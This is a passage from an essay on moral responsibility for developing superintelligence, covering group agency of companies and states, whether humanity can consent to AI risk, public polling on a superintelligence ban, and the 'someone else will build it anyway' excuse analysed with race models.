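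The reply also makes a company's moral agency depend on who works there. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes a hypothetical future Boeing in which AI systems do the work of many engineers, managers and quality inspectors. We generally blame only agents with some grasp of moral matters, so the paper questions whether we could hold such a company responsible in the same way as one staffed by people.

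List sees no barrier in principle to an organisation being a moral agent, because he thinks different mechanisms could make it responsive to moral reasons. But if today's AI systems aren't moral agents, a frontier AI company that hands its safety reviews to them risks losing the responsiveness that makes it a moral agent.

### Erskine's test for institutions

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, applies the idea of group agency to states and other formal organisations, which she calls institutional moral agents. She notes that scholars in her field have long described states as actors with interests and plans, but have rarely asked whether states can therefore have duties.

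Erskine's test for whether a body is a moral agent has five parts. The body must have an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, and it must last over time. It needs a decision procedure that can commit it to a course some or all of its members oppose, and that lets it examine its own reasons. It must be able to carry out its decisions, and it must conceive of itself as a unit. Erskine thinks that most states, multinational companies and non-governmental organisations pass, and that bodies such as the United Nations pass at least some of the time.

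A body that passes the test still has no duty to do what it can't. A small state with no AI industry can't stop an American or Chinese training run by itself, but it might have a duty to support a treaty.

Erskine doesn't think that institutions matter for their own sake, as people do. A company can have duties without being owed its survival. If a government closed a frontier company to prevent a catastrophe, it would have to consider the company's employees, customers and shareholders, but it would owe nothing further to the company itself. This also complicates punishment, because sanctions against a guilty state can hurt citizens who had no part in its decision.

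### One founder, or many branches of government

Suppose one founder holds most of the voting shares in a frontier company and can replace any director who disagrees with him, and the directors know this. Courtenage says it may be appropriate to blame a chief executive who has sole control, or who dictates to others so that they have no choice but to obey.

A founder who owns most of a company doesn't necessarily have sole control of it. He can't read every test result, so he relies on other people's assessments and on policies that apply in his absence. On those matters the company may form judgements that he doesn't share. Evidence of this would be a decision that the company kept to even though he opposed it. But if he can reverse any decision about launching superintelligence whenever he likes, the company's judgement on that question is his, and he should personally take most of the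 blame for a reckless launch.

It would be odd if a founder could keep his company from being a moral agent just by giving himself enough power. List proposes that regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they are structured so that they can bear responsibility. He applies this to the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. If the company truly lacked the capacity for responsibility, he says, nobody should have permitted it to run a ferry service. By the same reasoning, a regulator could refuse to let a founder-controlled company train the most dangerous systems until it had a safety body that the founder couldn't overrule or dismiss.

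A state with divided powers has the opposite problem, because no single person can commit it to a course of action. List argues that even deep conflict among members doesn't stop a group from being an agent, as long as we still need to treat it as one to explain what it does. The United States signs treaties, pays its debts and fights wars under presidents whom nearly half the voters opposed.

The US Constitution also provides a way to turn disagreement into a decision. A bill becomes law if both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Congress may never pass a law on superintelligence, but that would usually mean the country had a way to decide and failed to use it.

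A federal country contains several group agents. California, for instance, was able to pass SB 53 through its own legislature. Someone who blames "America" for a dangerous training run should therefore say whether the federal government, a state government or both had the power to prevent it.

### What the members still answer for

If a company is to blame for a launch, it doesn't follow that everyone who works there is. A payroll clerk who knew nothing about the launch has done nothing wrong. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that the responsibility of an organised group doesn't automatically pass to each member, because the group includes a method for making decisions as well as its members.

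List compares a company to a human body. The visual cortex helps a person to act, but the person, not the cortex, is the agent. The comparison is limited because an employee, unlike a cortex, can object to what the company is doing. List accepts that members bear their own responsibility when they knowingly and voluntarily play certain roles. Managers carry out the group's decisions, directors and owners authorise them, and founders design the procedures for making them.

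Courtenage goes too far when he says that we can't hold individuals responsible if policy or statute binds them to a particular decision. A policy can limit what a director may do in her post, but she can usually oppose it, refuse to apply it or resign. Pettit's view that members sometimes have excuses the company lacks is more plausible. An engineer may not have known about a test result in the company's files, while the company had every opportunity to combine its information.

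Directors B and C have no such excuse. Both can truthfully say they opposed the launch, but they knew that the board would vote claim by claim. B's vote on the safety evidence was decisive, and so was C's vote on the rival. Together they had the majority to demand a vote on the launch itself, so they could have stopped it without voting dishonestly. C is harder to excuse than B. She thought the evidence was inadequate, so if she accepted the result in silence, she let the company take a risk that she believed it had no right to take.

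## Can humanity as a whole decide, or consent?

Directors B and C could have stopped the launch because their board had a voting procedure. Humanity has no such procedure. If most of the world's 8 billion people wanted to delay superintelligence, they would have no meeting to attend and no rule for turning their votes into a decision. Yet people often say that humanity should decide whether to build it, or that nobody should build it without humanity's consent. The first claim treats humanity as an agent that might have duties, while the second treats it as billions of people whose lives somebody else is putting at risk.

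### Duties without a decision procedure

Humanity passes parts of Erskine's test for institutions. It outlasts its members, and many people think of themselves as belonging to it. But it has no procedure that could commit it to a course of action. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states, most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and any of five countries can veto action by the Security Council. If the UN is a moral agent, it is separate from humanity, just as a company is separate from its customers.

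People can still achieve things on a global scale. Every member of the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But each government made its own decision to join, so many agents cooperated without humanity having to be an agent itself.

If only agents can have duties, and humanity is not an agent, then "humanity must not build superintelligence yet" can't be literally true. Several philosophers have tried to explain how it could still be true, or to identify a true claim that it loosely expresses.

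In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagines three strangers who find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding badly. None of them can save him alone. Together they could free him in several ways, but they don't agree on one, and he dies. Held thinks we may still blame them for failing to form a group that could decide, provided any reasonable person would have seen the need.

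It would be absurd to blame a farmer in Malawi for humanity's failure to organise, because 8 billion people can't talk to each other as Held's three strangers can. People also disagree about whether faster AI development would endanger them or save them, whereas the strangers agree that the man needs rescuing. Held's argument works better for small groups, such as the heads of the leading AI companies. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all agree that it is time to pace AI development. If they believe this but never try to agree on how to do it, they look a lot like Held's strangers, who also failed to organise.

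Bill Wringe argues that the whole population of the world can have an obligation, for instance to make sure that everyone has enough to eat. The usual objection is that an obligation is pointless unless somebody can act on it. Wringe answers that humanity can bear an obligation that is addressed to individual people, who can understand it and act on it.

Critics may wonder what humanity's obligation adds if individuals do everything it requires. One answer is that it explains why individuals have duties and how those duties fit together. A researcher who declines to work on superintelligence and a voter who supports a treaty would both be doing part of what humanity owes. But neither could work out from Wringe's distinction how much they have to do.

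Stephanie Collins rejects the idea that an unorganised crowd can have duties. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), she argues that its members can each have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. One of Held's strangers might propose a plan, and another might say that he will follow it. On this view, individuals can have a duty to support a treaty or an international regulator for AI, even though humanity can't decide anything. A head of government can do far more to help than a farmer, so her duty is more demanding.

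Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks people can hold a duty jointly without forming a group agent, as long as they can act together. If two passers-by can lift a car off a cyclist only by working together, they have a joint duty to lift it, which neither has alone. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), she concludes, against Wringe, that all the people on Earth can't jointly hold a duty to end poverty or limit climate change, because they can't act jointly. The same reasoning would rule out a joint duty of all humanity to delay superintelligence, but not one held by the American and Chinese governments, which can negotiate with each other.

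Gunnar Björnsson's account is broader. He thinks, roughly, that people share an obligation if the result would follow in the normal way from each of them caring as much as morality requires. This makes good sense of the students' question about why "we" are still building superintelligence. They may mean that the race would end if everyone involved cared enough about everyone else's safety. But caring may not be enough, because someone who cares deeply about cancer patients and thinks the risk is small may want to build superintelligence sooner.

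Collins's view is probably the most useful because it doesn't require humanity to be or act as an agent. It also explains why the lack of a way for the world to make decisions isn't an excuse, since some people can help create one.

### Humanity's point of view

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, Toby Ord instead asks what humanity would do if people were well coordinated and cared about its long-term interests. He can ask this without claiming that humanity is a single agent. Economists often ask what a perfectly informed planner would do, and can learn from the answer even though no such planner exists.

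Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten. He thinks humanity's first priority should be to reduce such risks and keep them low. People could then spend a long time reflecting on what kind of future they want. Ord compares humanity to a person with thousands of years ahead of her, who wouldn't gamble everything to get somewhere a decade earlier.

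The method is good at exposing mistakes that nobody notices from inside a company or a country, such as a race that each company has a reason to join even though it makes everyone worse off.

But treating humanity as one person risks ignoring the differences between people, as the philosopher John Rawls said utilitarianism does. Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, humanity can't gamble without some people risking the lives of others, so Ord's method can't give anybody permission to impose the policy that looks best for humanity.

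### Why some unconsented risks are acceptable

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If everyone had an absolute right not to face risks they hadn't consented to, nobody could drive, fly a plane over a town or light a fire in a terraced house. A driver, for example, puts every pedestrian on her route at some risk without asking them. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000.

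One alternative is to allow any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, thinks this is too permissive, because it would let a factory poison a few neighbours whenever its customers gained enough. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he concludes that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

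Driving can pass this test. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, but pedestrians can drive too, and even if they don't, they benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The law also limits the danger by requiring licences, brakes and insurance.

Building superintelligence does much worse, because hardly anybody can impose a similar risk in return and no law guarantees the people at risk a share of the benefits. The defence that AI belongs to a wider system of technological risks, including aviation and new medicines, from which nearly everyone gains is reasonable for a chatbot but less so for superintelligence. People gain from that system because they usually survive its failures and can learn from them, and a disaster that killed everyone would end it. Even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or about 67 years of road deaths.

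Hansson's test doesn't rule out superintelligence forever. A company could come closer to passing it if outsiders could check its safety evidence, if a public authority set the acceptable risk, and if people in poor countries had an enforceable claim to the medicines.

The forum essay *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control* objects to the race on different grounds, citing Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means. It warns against treating those who bear today's risks as instruments of progress. This isn't quite the right objection, because the company's plan doesn't require anyone to die. But the company can still wrong the people it puts at risk, just as a speeding driver can wrong pedestrians without using them.

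### Who could reasonably object?

Under contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. This doesn't give every person a veto, because each person's objection has to be compared with the objections that others would have to the alternative. A pedestrian couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allows driving, for example, because a ban would burden other people much more than the small risk burdens her.

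Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety research would lower the risk to 5%. A healthy 20-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving if the company launches now. She has about a 99% chance of living another ten years, so if the company waits, her chance of living until the launch and surviving it is 0.99 × 95%, or about 94%. She therefore has a strong objection to launching now.

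But a 78-year-old man might have only an even chance of living ten more years. Waiting lowers his chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 47.5%, so he loses more by waiting than she gains. Scanlon's theory normally compares people one at a time and doesn't add their objections together, so the greater number of young people can't by itself outweigh his objection. If only the size of each person's gain or loss mattered, his objection would be stronger.

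Her objection is still stronger, because the company would be putting her in danger, while the danger to him comes from old age. A dying man may ask a driver to hurry to the hospital, but he can't ask for a route with a one in five chance of killing a pedestrian. The man's best reply is that the 20-year-old would also benefit from the cures, but she can get the same benefits ten years later at a quarter of the risk. If waiting didn't lower the risk, her objection would be much weaker.

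Contractualists disagree about when to assess a risk. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging it by each person's prospects beforehand, which makes it easier to justify a vaccine that improves every child's chances even though a few will still die. Others say the complaints of those who die shouldn't count for less just because nobody knew in advance who they would be. This dispute matters less for a launch that kills everyone or no one, because no minority would die while everyone else benefits. It matters more if AI might cause a smaller disaster, such as a pandemic that kills one person in 20.

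### Majorities, presumed consent and children

If unanimous consent is impossible, one alternative is a majority vote, such as the solid majority of the world's population that Haggstrom demands. Democracies already vote on risks such as nuclear power. Most people accept losing these votes because they will win others, and because constitutions protect them from the worst a majority might do. A world vote on superintelligence would have neither safeguard. If 60% voted in favour, 3.2 billion people would face a risk of death that they had refused, and if the launch went badly, they would have no later vote to win.

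Majority support still matters. A launch is harder to justify if most people oppose it, because the company can't even claim that its victims generally wanted it. But majority support is better understood as a necessary condition for a justified launch than as consent.

A company might also claim hypothetical consent, arguing that people would agree if they understood the benefits. Doctors rely on something like this when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they can't ask him and he may die before he wakes. But people who could soon be living with superintelligence can be asked, and many have said no. Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. For example, someone who would have accepted a bet, but never did, doesn't owe the money when it loses.

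Using a chatbot doesn't count as consent to superintelligence, because nobody can leave the planet to avoid a bad launch. David Hume argued similarly in 1748 that a poor man doesn't consent to his government just by staying in the country, any more than a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

More than 2 billion people are children. Parents can consent to a dangerous operation for a child who needs it, but as guardians, they must choose what is good for her. A parent with a fatal illness couldn't volunteer his healthy daughter for a risky experiment that might cure him. Voting for an early launch of superintelligent AI would be uncomfortably similar, although she might gain from the launch too.

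Future people can't consent to the decision to build superintelligent AI, which may also determine who they are or whether they exist at all. Some philosophers say that people who never exist have no complaint, so extinction wrongs only those alive when it happens. Even if that is right, a launch that humanity survives could leave later generations under a system they never chose and can't remove. Somebody has to represent those generations, and many theorists say states should do so as trustees of humanity.

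### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October.

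The Statement's website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's version of the same petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People with such different politics rarely sign the same petition, but only supporters sign a petition, so the signatures can't show what share of the public agrees.

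Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, says the Statement is "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That describes the first condition well but leaves out the second. If scientists agreed that a system was safe but most people still didn't want it, the prohibition would continue under the Statement.

The second condition is also vague. The Statement doesn't specify which public must support superintelligence, how large a majority counts as strong, or who would measure that support. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, restates the condition as "widespread public consent". Consent is more demanding than buy-in. Someone who has given up hope of stopping a technology may tell a pollster that she supports it, but that hardly authorises a company to risk her life.

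At the same time, the institute published a poll for which the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, critics warn of extreme risks, and many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks.

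The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds two survey answers together to get its main result of 64%. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, reports the answers separately in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Thirty per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe.

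Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports 64% agreement with the Statement, but that figure combines two groups that want different things. Proof of safety would satisfy one group (34%) but not the other (30%), and neither answer mentions public support. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstates the results further when he says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, but Bryson Gillette says 16% would accept either that or normal business development, and another 16% gave ambiguous answers.

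In the same poll, 67% of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Among people who knew most about what current AI can do, 79% accepted the extinction argument, compared with 48% of those who knew least. Yet people who work in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. They may understand something that others don't, or their jobs may affect their judgement, but the poll doesn't show which.

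Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, says that nobody building these systems has been "asking humanity if this is OK" and adds, "We did", but the institute asked 2,000 people in one country.

### Polls in other countries and with other questions

The broadest later survey, which Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, covered the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a sample of more than 2,000 people in each country and a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents chose between pausing further development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for the sake of significant benefits. Between 45% and 51% chose a pause, and between 31% and 40% chose to continue.

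Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. It also reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind in AI for a safer approach. This is evidence against the assumption that voters will punish any government that slows down alone. But the main question was about more advanced AI in general, so someone could want a pause now without wanting to prohibit superintelligence, or the reverse.

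In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment. Respondents seemed more worried about losing control of AI than about its intelligence.

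Evidence from outside the West is thinner. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults in November 2026, in which 59% said that fears of losing control of AI were definitely or probably justified. Someone can consider those fears justified and still want their country to build the technology first. The six countries in the Politico poll have about 650 million people, or 8% of humanity. None of these surveys included China or India, which together have more than a third of the world's population.

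The results of American polls from September 2026 depend heavily on how the questions were worded. A Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters found 68% in favour of a proposed bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so respondents could not support the pause alone. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters polled by Bryson Gillette opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

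Many people choose slowing AI development over stopping it when polls offer both options. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. The Politico poll asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose a pause, while 22% didn't know.

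In the Western countries surveyed, polls show no sign of strong public support for building superintelligence soon, and in the United States and Britain most people say they oppose it or want proof of safety first. But answers to an online survey are a poor substitute for a decision people have had time to discuss. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that AI is a varied and shifting concept, and few respondents will have thought about superintelligence before the survey described it to them.

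Governments could consult the public better by holding citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence for several days before they vote. This would partly address Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, that the public has had "virtually no input" into AI. An assembly couldn't consent for everyone else, but it would show what people think once they know more.

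### Handing over the decision

Nate Soares addresses the worry that a few AI developers might end up controlling everyone's future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks the people who happen to be in charge when the danger arrives may have to prevent the catastrophe. He wants them to make the world safe from AI, then leave decisions about what the future will be like to a better process that lets people's moral views improve. If the ancient Romans had been able to fix their values forever, we might still have slavery, and our descendants may find some of our values just as bad.

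This is a good answer to developers who want to impose their own values. It is less helpful on consent, because developers who use a powerful AI to make the world safe would have put everyone at risk before handing over the decision. They would also choose how the decision was then made, and they might find reasons to keep their power a little longer. Soares relies partly on the good intentions of the researchers he knows, but an executive or a government could overrule those researchers.

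Soares and Yudkowsky now prioritise a ban on superintelligence. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate the question of whether to rush ahead from what to do with a superintelligence that people could control. They argue that governments can agree on a ban without agreeing about religion or justice, just as neighbours who disagree about everything else can agree to put out a fire.

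For the later question, they suggest building an AI that would act on the "coherent extrapolated volition" of all living humans, which is roughly what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. This ambitious form of hypothetical consent can't justify the first launch, because somebody would have to take the risk of building the machine before anyone could consult it about whether to build it.

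Dario Amodei has defended self-determination in arguing against rule by AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that we should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". The principle applies equally to a company that launches superintelligence because it trusts its own judgement more than the public's.

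The main objection to all these proposals is that waiting for agreement is also a choice, and the people who die in the meantime didn't consent to it either. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so even if superintelligence could have saved all of them, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. The delay might well do that if it were spent on serious safety research, but not if diplomats argued about voting rules while nobody made AI safer.

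Requiring everyone to agree would amount to deciding never to build superintelligence, because any one of 8 billion people could refuse forever. The Statement avoids this by asking only for broad consensus and strong support. But it doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions have been met, so a prohibition could last for decades after the reasons for it had gone. People dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured could fairly object if nobody had reviewed the evidence in all that time. Governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance who will assess the safety evidence and how much public support is enough, and by making the prohibition expire every few years unless they vote to renew it.

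## Does "someone else will build it anyway" excuse anyone?

A company that launched superintelligence without the world's agreement could still argue that if it had held back, somebody else would have launched anyway. A company that uses this no-difference argument concedes a great deal, because it needs the argument only if it would be better for nobody to build superintelligence now. If it thought the benefits of building now were greater than the dangers, it could simply say so.

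The argument has four premises:

1. If the company doesn't build superintelligence, a rival will.
2. The rival will build it just as soon and no more safely.
3. The company doesn't make matters worse in some other way by taking part, for example by drawing more rivals into the race.
4. An act is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it.

If all four are true, the company may build superintelligence.

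The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since somebody will always accept those jobs too. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from a torturer, so at least one of its premises must be false in his case, though a different premise may be false for an AI company.

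### How certain is the substitute?

"Someone else will build it" is a forecast, though people often state it as a fact. Suppose any superintelligence built today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a company thinks a rival is 70% likely to build one if it doesn't. If the company builds, the risk is 20%. If it holds back, the risk is 70% of 20%, or 14%. Building therefore adds 6 percentage points to the risk, or 480 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Even if the company were 95% sure that a rival would build one, building would add 1 percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths.

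A weapons laboratory can probably replace Glover's scientist within weeks. But only a handful of companies have the money, chips and staff to replace a frontier AI company, so the company should be less confident than the scientist that someone else would do the work.

The risk that someone wrongly decides to build superintelligence also grows with the number of actors able to build it. Suppose five actors could each build it alone, and that building it would be a mistake. Each studies the question honestly and independently, but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that building is good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one builds is about 41%. With a single actor it would be 10%, and with ten it would be about 65%. This can happen even if no actor is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom,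 Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

The curse makes it more likely that someone will build, but this doesn't mean that someone else will. Each of the five actors should consider only the chance that at least one of the other four builds. If each has a 10% chance of building, that chance is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. If an actor held back, there would be a 66% chance that nobody built.

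The curse is also a reason for each actor to distrust its own judgement. Suppose building is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five actors has a 90% chance of judging correctly either way. If one thinks building is good and the other four think it is bad, the chance that the one is right is about 1 in 730. This assumes the actors judge independently. If the four all relied on the same mistaken study, their agreement would count for much less.

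Requiring three of the five to agree before anyone builds would cut the chance of a mistaken launch from 41% to under 1%. Requiring all five would cut it further, but if building were right, there would be a 41% chance that at least one actor wrongly blocked it.

The curse gets worse if the actors accept the no-difference argument and each decides to build as soon as it sees that someone else is going to. One mistaken optimist is then enough to make the rest build too, so there is a 41% chance that all five will race, usually with four of them believing that nobody should.

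### Would the rival build as soon, and no more safely?

If one developer holds back and a rival builds the same system a year later, the world still gains a year. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk annually, as in one of Bostrom's examples, a 20% risk falls to 18% in that year. This 2-point reduction is more than the 0.8 points needed to justify a year's delay, so holding back would save lives on balance even if the rival were certain to build the system eventually.

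Companies more often claim that a rival would be less careful. This may be true, but it is a different argument, because it implies that the company's choice matters. A company that uses this argument needs evidence that it would build superintelligence more safely than its rivals, and it can't also say that its choice makes no difference.

When Carlsmith imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about the version without it. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results. But he adds that anyone making this comparison should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be testing models for a government or doing safety research at a university, and a comparison that only removes the company leaves out that work.

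Glover makes a similar point about the weapons scientist. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for socially useful research. If he accepts, the person who would have taken the job might not do anything useful instead, because that person probably isn't choosing work for its usefulness.

### What one more competitor does

The scientist's choice also affects other people's choices. Glover thinks taking the job may make weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, while refusing it on principle may make it less so. Refusing also lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. AI executives who call for restraint while building more powerful systems have that problem.

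Glover calls such effects spirals when they feed on themselves. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. A small political party that gains votes looks more likely to win, so it attracts more votes. A new AI company could start a spiral by convincing investors that the field is worth entering and rivals that they need to hurry.

OpenAI's history shows how this might happen. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later released in a lawsuit, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They and several others founded OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Nobody can prove what would have happened without OpenAI, but it was founded as an alternative to Google, and people involved in it went on to start two more competitors.

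Even if a new company attracts no others, it may change how carefully the existing ones work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

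A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

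*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose complete safety, but a third team raises the risk of disaster to 33%, and five teams raise it to 60%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so its own missing precautions are less likely to cause the disaster. The advantage it gets from cutting them stays the same.

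Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when all the teams know everyone's. In the fully public case, the strongest team can see how close its nearest rival is, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% risk of disaster. Putting *μ* = 2 into the formulas gives these risks:

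| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. More teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because only the weaker teams then take risks and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Making all capabilities public can also be safer than having each team know only its own, if capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, *μ* = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and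 78% when each team knows only its own.

The high figures depend on the assumption that teams hate losing almost as much as they hate disaster. That would be an odd preference if a disaster would kill everyone, including the winners, and an enmity of 0.1 might be more realistic. At that level, with *μ* = 2, five teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety. But if they know every team's capabilities, the risk of disaster is still 12%, because a narrow lead tempts even fairly friendly teams to cut corners on safety.

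The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how a company could make a disaster more likely without winning the race. "Someone else would have built it anyway" is not an adequate defense for that company, because with fewer competitors, another developer might have built it more carefully. The model fixes the number of teams in advance, so it can't show whether one company's entry attracts others.

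### Harm that nobody makes worse alone

A company might admit that it adds to the danger but say that it adds too little to matter. Glover replies with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so this time each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that he has done nobody any noticeable harm.

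Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person does a share of it even if nobody can perceive that share. In his example, a bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 villagers does as much harm as when he took all 100 beans from one villager. Similarly, a company that raises the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point can't treat that increase as zero, because it amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

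But sometimes one person's share is zero. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses a case from the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). X and Y shoot a man at the same moment. Philosophers call his death overdetermined, because either bullet alone would have killed him just as quickly. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither X nor Y individually made him worse off, yet he would be alive if neither had fired.

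Suppose that two AI companies finish systems with the same flaw, and that launching either system would kill everyone. Both companies launch on the same morning. Each could truthfully say that everyone would have died even if it had not launched. If premise 4 is right, neither company did anything wrong, even though their launches killed everyone.

Parfit answered in 1984 that we shouldn't judge an act only by its own effects, because it can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid blaming innocent people, he counted only the smallest set of acts without which the harm wouldn't have happened. That set includes X's and Y's shots, but not the shot a third man fired into the air, because removing it as well would save nobody.

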